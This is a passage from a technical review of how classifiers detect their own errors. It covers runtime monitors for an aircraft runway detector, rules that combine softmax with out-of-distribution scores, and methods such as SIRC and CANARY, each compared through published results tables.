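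People also disagree about what counts as a failure. The most experienced radiologist judged 10% of the internal test outlines to be failures, three times the majority vote's share. The same radiologist, working alone, had labelled the 400 scans used to set the thresholds and found 52 failures. The thresholds therefore reflected a stricter standard than the test did, which may have helped the scores catch every failure that the majority identified.

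Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026) argue in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications* that current evaluations allow general comparisons of methods but ignore how clinics define the thresholds they use.

### Monitoring a landing aircraft

Aviation offers a source of information that most image classifiers lack. An aircraft has instruments that report its position and angle, so a monitor can check whether a camera image comes from a situation the system was designed for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they watch:

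- **Operating conditions.** The monitor applies written rules, such as a maximum distance from the runway, before the network runs.
- **Input distribution.** The monitor compares the image with the training images, also before the network runs and without using its features.
- **Model errors.** The monitor looks for signs of a mistake in the network's features or outputs. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring, the term that Guérin and colleagues use for detecting a network's failures.

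Under this scheme, most "OOD detectors", including energy and the Mahalanobis distance, belong in the last group. Dario and colleagues argue that an odd feature value may come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, so the value cannot be used to tell these causes apart.

They tried one simple monitor of each type on a network that finds runways in computer-generated images of landings. The first checked that the aircraft was within a cone-shaped approach, for instance no more than 3 nautical miles away and within 4 degrees to either side. The second flagged images with extreme brightness, saturation, edge content or entropy (here a measure of visual variety). The third was a box monitor like Outside-the-Box, built from the network's outputs for correct detections in training.

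The test set had 2,212 images of 79 runways not in the training data. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported a false one. The columns for rejected and accepted images give shares of the whole test set, so "wrong and accepted" is the generalized risk. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
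|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors catch about half of all errors, which Dario and colleagues emphasize as a sign that they complement one another. However, they also reject about 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The error rate among accepted images falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Most of that improvement comes from the monitor of model errors, while the other two reject images that the network gets wrong only slightly more often than average.

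The rule about operating conditions is a weak detector of errors, but it can still be useful. An aviation authority may want the system switched off outside its approved conditions even when its output would be correct.

In a second experiment, the researchers added fog, noise, blur and brightness to the images. They tested only the other two monitors because the instruments' readings stayed the same. With the mildest noise, the network still classified 68% of images correctly, but the input monitor rejected nearly all the images. This prevented any errors from getting through but made the system effectively unusable. For this reason, Badea and colleagues distinguish detectable shifts from harmful ones in their work on chest X-rays.

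The monitor of model errors had the opposite problem. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected only 6% of those but 46% of the images the network got right. This is probably because the monitor examines the network's outputs for each runway detected, so it has nothing to examine if noise prevents the network from detecting anything.

Dario and colleagues accept frequent rejections of corrupted images because they expect such images to be rare, but they conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for a safety-critical system. Their monitors were deliberately simple and all the images were synthetic, so better designs may reject fewer usable images.

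### What depends on the task

The case for using softmax by default also holds in medical classification, both on familiar images and under covariate shift. The warning against choosing a method by its results on familiar data holds there too. However, neither medical benchmark of classifiers tested entirely new classes, and on ordinary photographs other scores did better than softmax when the classes were new.

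Disagreement among networks ranked errors worse than softmax for thyroid nodules but much better for liver outlines, so whether it makes a good score depends on the task. The softmax probability already refers to the one decision that matters in classification, but in segmentation it refers to single points. Comparing whole outlines keeps information about their shape that averaging over points loses. A runway detector can also fail by producing no output, and a score attached to each detection cannot flag a runway that the detector missed.

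Thresholds need local testing in each of these settings. The liver thresholds worked at dozens of outside sites, but the thyroid thresholds failed on another collection. A hospital could not have predicted either outcome from the system's results on its original data.

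## Does combining two scores work better than one?

Softmax scores were the best general choice for detecting errors on known classes, while scores such as the maximum logit often did better on new classes. A deployed system may have both kinds of failure, so combining two scores seems natural.

### The best rule for a mix of inputs

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best possible rule for a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It depends on two quantities. The expected error $r(x)$ is the probability that the classifier mislabels $x$ if $x$ is a familiar input. The likelihood ratio $g(x)$ is how many times more common such an input is among unfamiliar data than among familiar data:

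$$g(x) = \frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}.$$

The rule comes from comparing the cost of accepting a prediction with the cost of rejecting it. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. For a familiar input, a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$. For an unfamiliar one, accepting costs $a$ and rejecting costs $b$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{familiar}}(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)\,a \;<\; (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{familiar}}(x)\,c + \pi\,p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)\,b.$$

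Dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{familiar}}(x)$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x) + (a-b)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) \;<\; c.$$

The best score is therefore the expected error plus a multiple of the likelihood ratio, with low values meaning "accept".

Suppose rejecting a familiar input incurs a loss of 0.3, accepting an unfamiliar input incurs a loss 1 greater than rejecting it, and 10% of inputs are unfamiliar. An input with $r = 0.05$ and $g = 4$ scores $0.05 + (0.1/0.9) \times 4$, or 0.49. This is above 0.3, so the system should reject the input, even though the classifier would be 95% likely to label it correctly if it were familiar. If only 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, the same input would score 0.09 and the system should accept it.

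When every rejection has a loss of $c$ and every wrong prediction has a loss of 1, counting any prediction on an input from a new class as wrong, the formula reduces to Chow's rule: accept a prediction if its total probability of being wrong is below $c$. A single score would be enough if it measured that probability accurately, but each available score measures only part of it, so combining two can help.

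Costs are hard to state, so Franc and colleagues also let the user set limits, such as accepting at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. The best score still has the form $r(x) + \mu\,g(x)$, and the limits determine $\mu$. They tested this on synthetic data, where they could calculate $r$ and $g$ exactly. The unfamiliar inputs lay in the middle of a known class, where the classifier was confident. No threshold on $r$ alone met both limits. With $g$ alone, the classifier got 15.7% of the accepted familiar inputs wrong, compared with 13.3% for the best combination.

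For a real system, nobody knows $g$, because calculating it requires knowing the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, which are mostly inputs that nobody anticipated. Their share, $\pi$, is usually unknown too. The theorem assumes the distributions are known, so practical methods use a softmax score in place of $r$ and an OOD score in place of $g$.

With these substitutes the gains can be tiny. Franc and colleagues combined softmax with nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 images as new classes. At the same limits, the error rate among accepted familiar images was 0.676% with softmax, 0.665% with the distance and 0.652% with both. The combination therefore made about two fewer errors per 10,000 accepted images than softmax alone. To compute their metric, they also chose $\mu$ on the same labelled examples they reported results for, which favours the combination.

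### An early combined score

Xia and Bouganis (2022) had already proposed a combined score, called SIRC, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They pointed out that the system needs to separate right from wrong predictions on familiar images, but doesn't need to separate misclassified familiar images from images of new classes, because it should reject both. SIRC therefore adds a second score to softmax to improve the detection of new classes, while aiming to preserve how softmax ranks familiar images.

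The second score measures the size of the image's features. One version uses all the features, and another uses the residual, the part that the main patterns in the training data don't explain. Neither version uses the predicted class.

Xia and Bouganis reported that SIRC consistently matched or beat softmax on large image datasets with convolutional networks. Later results on transformers were mixed. In an ImageNet test by Li, Sha and colleagues, the residual version of SIRC did worse than softmax. Its AURC × 1,000 (lower is better) was 245 against 241 with new classes close to the known ones, and 103 against 98 with more distant ones. Shin and Kim tested it on shifted images of known classes. Its failure AUROC was lower than that of softmax on ViT-B/16 (0.847 against 0.854) but slightly higher on Swin-B, another transformer (0.832 against 0.830).

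### Giving each score its own threshold

Li and colleagues keep the two scores separate. Their system accepts a prediction only if an OOD score passes one threshold and the softmax probability passes another. They judge such systems with two metrics:

- **DS-F1** is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are right, and recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly.
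- **DS-AURC** looks at every possible share of familiar inputs accepted, takes the lowest error rate that any pair of thresholds achieves there, and averages these rates. Every accepted new-class image counts as an error.

Both metrics also depend on the classifier's accuracy. A classifier with 77.3% accuracy cannot have a recall above 77.3%, so its DS-F1 cannot exceed 87.2%, even with perfect scores.

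Li and colleagues use the metrics to choose between their standard and CutMix networks, which the two separate tests had ranked in opposite orders. The standard network does better on both metrics, but this result depends on the second score and the new classes. When the second score is KLM, as in their example, the standard network has the lower (better) DS-AURC × 1,000, averaged over four far datasets (351 against 391). When it is nearest-neighbour distance, CutMix has the lower average (312 against 335).

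They then paired softmax with 18 other scores. The table compares softmax alone with the best pair in each test.

| Familiar data | New classes | AURC × 1,000, softmax alone | DS-AURC × 1,000, best pair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | 202.6 | 196.5 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 368.1 | 313.1 | 15% |
| ImageNet | near | 241.4 | 226.2 | 6% |
| ImageNet | far | 98.2 | 77.3 | 21% |

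The second score helped mostly with far new classes. The gains in DS-F1 were smaller. On CIFAR-100, the best pair raised DS-F1 from 57.0% to 59.2% for far classes and from 67.4% to 67.7% for near ones. The difference between near and far classes was also smaller on a larger ImageNet network, where adding ReAct (the energy score with unusually large features clipped) reduced DS-AURC by 13% for near classes and 18% for far ones.

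### Why the second score cannot lose

Both metrics use thresholds chosen with the test labels. If the second score is useless, its threshold can be set so low that every input passes, which leaves softmax alone. Adding a score therefore cannot make the result worse, even if the score is random numbers. Li and colleagues prove this and present it as an advantage, but it also means that an improvement alone is not evidence that the second score is useful. For example, pairing softmax with itself, which adds no information, lowered the CIFAR-100 figure for near classes from 202.6 to 202.4.

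One of their experiments avoids the problem. They chose thresholds for softmax and ReAct on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, then applied those thresholds to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits. The table gives F1 on the test data, in percent.

| How the thresholds were chosen | Softmax only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| in advance, on validation data | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
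| afterwards, with the test labels | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

With thresholds chosen in advance, the pair still beat the better single score by 1.1 points. But choosing them in advance lowered the pair's result by 5.9 points, more than five times the gain from adding the second score. The best softmax threshold for the pair was 0.93 on the validation data and 0.37 on the test data. This is a single case, but it suggests that finding thresholds that still work after a shift can matter more than adding a score.

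Another of their results looks like a computing error. They report that ViM, a score that combines logits with the feature residual, works well as the OOD score but badly in place of softmax. Under their rule, a prediction must pass both thresholds, so swapping the two scores' roles makes no difference. Yet the reported DS-F1 for near classes is 67.5% when softmax detects errors and ViM is the OOD score, and 47.3% when they are swapped. Perhaps they didn't try a suitable range of thresholds for ViM. Whatever the cause, these figures are not good evidence against using ViM to detect errors.

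### Better training as an alternative

Li and colleagues also propose SURE+, a training recipe that makes the classifier itself more reliable. It combines several existing techniques:

- It trains on ordinary images, on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, and on images mixed with textures.
- Its optimizer favours solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss.
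- The final network uses a running average of the weights from training.

On CIFAR-100, retraining with SURE+ raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax as the only score, it also reduced DS-AURC by 14% for near new classes and 15% for far ones. Adding the best second score to the standard network reduced DS-AURC by only 3% for near classes and 15% for far ones, and it required a second threshold.

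The two approaches can also work together. Adding nearest-neighbour distance to the SURE+ network lowered its DS-AURC × 1,000 for far classes from 314 to 253. For near classes on ImageNet, however, a network trained only with the texture method, PixMix, did better with the Mahalanobis distance (139.8) than the best SURE+ pair (144.7).

### CANARY

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, combines softmax with a feature-based score and needs no examples of shifted or unfamiliar data. They designed it to use information that softmax misses. Near any given input, the softmax probability responds to changes in only one direction of the feature space, which has 768 dimensions in ViT-B/16. Most of the other directions contain no useful information about errors, so the method has to find the ones that do.

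CANARY works as follows:

1. It runs the finished classifier on the training images and keeps the features of those it labels correctly.
2. It finds the 512 directions in which these features vary most and removes them, since they mostly separate the classes and softmax already uses that information. What remains is the residual. For ViT-B/16, it has 256 dimensions.
3. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th nearest training residual *of the predicted class*. A large distance means that the image is unusual for its label.
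4. It converts this distance and the softmax probability to percentiles, using correctly labelled validation images. For example, $s_r = 0.1$ means that only 10% of those images had a larger distance, and $s_m = 0.5$ means that the softmax probability is in the middle of their range.
5. It combines the two percentiles, with a weight $w$ chosen on ordinary validation images:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r.$$

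Suppose prediction A has $s_m = 0.5$ and $s_r = 0.1$, while prediction B has $s_m = 0.4$ and $s_r = 0.9$. With $w = 0.95$, A scores −0.77 and B −0.88, so A ranks higher, as it does with softmax alone. With $w = 0.70$, A scores −1.18 and B −0.67, so B ranks higher because A's features are very unusual for its label.

Shin and Kim found that a score's performance on its own poorly predicts how much it adds to another score. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all the training images improved the residual score's failure AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the residual score with softmax, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because softmax already contained most of the same information.

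They tested CANARY on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet with each of five networks, making 385 test conditions. By excess AURC, it matched or improved on softmax in 382. These are the average results for each network:

| Network | Weight on softmax | Excess AURC × 1,000, softmax | Excess AURC × 1,000, CANARY | Reduction | Gain in failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 0.7% | 0.0008 |
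| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 1.2% | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 7% | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 74.2 | 66.6 | 10% | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 87.5 | 78.0 | 11% | 0.0088 |

Shin and Kim don't report how many of the 382 conditions were exact ties, but at most 74 can be, because CANARY had the best excess AURC of all 20 scores, including softmax, in 308 conditions. The true number is probably much smaller.

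Near-ties matter more, because ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 supply 154 of the 385 conditions, and on these networks CANARY is almost the same score as softmax. On noisy images, it raised the failure AUROC of ViT-B/16 by an average of 0.0002. Shin and Kim dismiss CANARY's worst loss, also 0.0002, as random variation, so gains of that size should not count for much either. The conditions are also far from independent, since 375 of them come from testing five networks on the same 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The count of 382 is good evidence that CANARY rarely does harm, but the table is a better guide to how much it helps.

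The benefit tends to be larger where softmax ranks errors less well. For two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, CANARY gained 0.08 percentage points of failure AUROC on the one with the better softmax ranking and 0.42 on the other. A user can therefore get a rough idea of whether CANARY is worth adding by checking how well softmax ranks errors on ordinary validation images.

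CANARY's largest gains came on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes. On EfficientNet-B4, failure AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841. But fDBD, a single OOD score based on distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, did better than CANARY on those images with all five networks. On ViT-B/16, it reached 0.856, compared with 0.829 for CANARY and 0.827 for softmax. In other conditions, fDBD fell as much as 0.066 below softmax. CANARY gives softmax a heavy weight, which limits both its losses and its gains.

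None of the 385 conditions contains new classes, so the results don't test the likelihood-ratio part of Franc and colleagues' rule. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch an error when the input's features are typical of the wrong class. This may have happened with the malignant skin lesions that looked benign.

### When does a second score add information?

A second score can also make detection worse. In ShiftGuard, Gogulapati measured how far each CIFAR-10 image's features lay from the average for its predicted class. Gogulapati then combined this distance with softmax and entropy in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the three into an estimated probability of error.

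| Score | Failure AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.923 | 8 |
| Softmax and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| Softmax, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 |

Entropy added almost nothing because it ranked the images in nearly the same order as softmax. Distance ranked them quite differently, but adding it made the combination worse. Giving distance a weight of zero in the regression would have avoided this, but the weights had to be learned from 1,000 separate images, only 76 of them misclassified. DS-F1 and DS-AURC, by contrast, can use the test labels to discard an unhelpful score.

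Gogulapati suggests, without testing it, that the type of regression was partly responsible, because it is fitted to give accurate probabilities rather than a good ranking. Most correct predictions also had softmax probabilities very close to 1, so even a modest weight on distance could reorder them. CANARY's conversion to percentiles spreads out these crowded values, which may be one reason CANARY avoids the problem. The two methods also measure distance differently, and ShiftGuard's results come from one training run on clean images, so those results don't show that distances are useless in general.

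Kalita and Singh, who score predictions by how they respond to small changes in the image, give a condition for when a second score can help. Let $z$ be the original logits and $t$ the second score. If

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{right} \mid z, t) = \mathbb{P}(\text{right} \mid z),$$

then no combination of $z$ and $t$ can rank errors better than the best score based on $z$ alone. To be useful, the second score must differ between right and wrong predictions *that have the same logits*. A score can detect errors well on its own and still fail this test.

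Whether the label survives a small alteration mostly repeats what the logits already show. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the winner leads by 2. The label can change only if the winner falls and another class rises by a combined total of at least 2. More generally, if an alteration changes the logits by a vector $\Delta$, a new label requires

$$\text{lead} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2.$$

A label change therefore mainly indicates a small lead, which one can calculate from the original logits. To test whether the size of $\Delta$ adds information, Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar leads. Among these, the size of $\Delta$ separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515. Adding label stability changed the AUROC by 0.001 in a model that already used softmax and the lead.

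However, the condition compares a second score with the *best* score computable from the logits, and the softmax baseline may be worse than that. Averaging the softmax probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image raised failure AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 for networks trained directly on CIFAR-10. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging improves the probabilities, whereas counting how often the copies' predictions agree only gives a noisier measure of the same information.

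Their consistency score did help when the logits were distorted. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, it detected errors better than the lead did, but this benefit did not extend to kinds of shift left out of the fitting data. It also separated ordinary images from images altered by a weak adversarial attack with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax. The attack made wrong predictions look more confident than ordinary ones. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it, but fewer of the attacks then change the label.

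The same condition helps explain why a second score adds more for far new classes than for near ones. A far class can change the features or the level of the logits without lowering the softmax probability, while a near class may leave little for a second score to detect.

### One fused score or two thresholds?

Franc and colleagues' theorem supports combining the two scores into one, at least when both are accurate. Separate thresholds on the two scores cannot reproduce its rule. Suppose the system should accept an input when the expected error and the weighted likelihood ratio add up to less than 0.3. Limits of 0.3 on each would accept an input with scores of 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5. Lowering both limits to 0.15 would prevent this, but would also reject an input with scores of 0.2 and 0, which the system should accept.

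Two thresholds might still do better when the scores only roughly measure these quantities. Li and colleagues report results for both SIRC, which uses one threshold, and pairs of scores, which use two, but the pairs' thresholds were chosen using the test labels, which gives them an advantage. A fair comparison would fix the weight and all the thresholds in advance.

The two designs also need different data for tuning:

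| | Fused score | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What the user must choose | a weight and one threshold | two thresholds |
| What familiar data can determine | a weight for detecting errors on known classes, and the error rate at each threshold | the share of familiar inputs that each threshold rejects |
| What requires examples of unfamiliar inputs | the best weight for a given mix | the best balance between the thresholds |
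| What happens if new classes become more common | the best weight changes | the best pair of thresholds changes |

Adding a second threshold increases the number of calibration images needed for a statistical guarantee. Gogulapati's method tries 21 possible thresholds for each score and corrects for the number of rules it tests, because testing more rules raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. With one fused score, a threshold would have to accept at least 118 calibration images without an error to guarantee an error rate below 5%, with 95% confidence across all 21 rules. Two scores with 21 thresholds each give 441 pairs, which raises the minimum to 178.

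A poorly chosen combined score can also do worse than a single score. With 250 labelled images, ShiftGuard could guarantee a 5% error rate while accepting 71% of test images using entropy alone. After adding distance to the score, it could not guarantee that rate at any threshold. With 1,000 labelled images, it accepted 85% using entropy alone and 81% with distance added.

One practical advantage of two thresholds is that they show why the system rejected an input. If many images suddenly fail the OOD threshold, an engineer might check the camera or scanner. An image that passes that threshold but has a low softmax probability may just be a hard case for a person to label. A fused score hides this difference unless the system also stores the two original scores.
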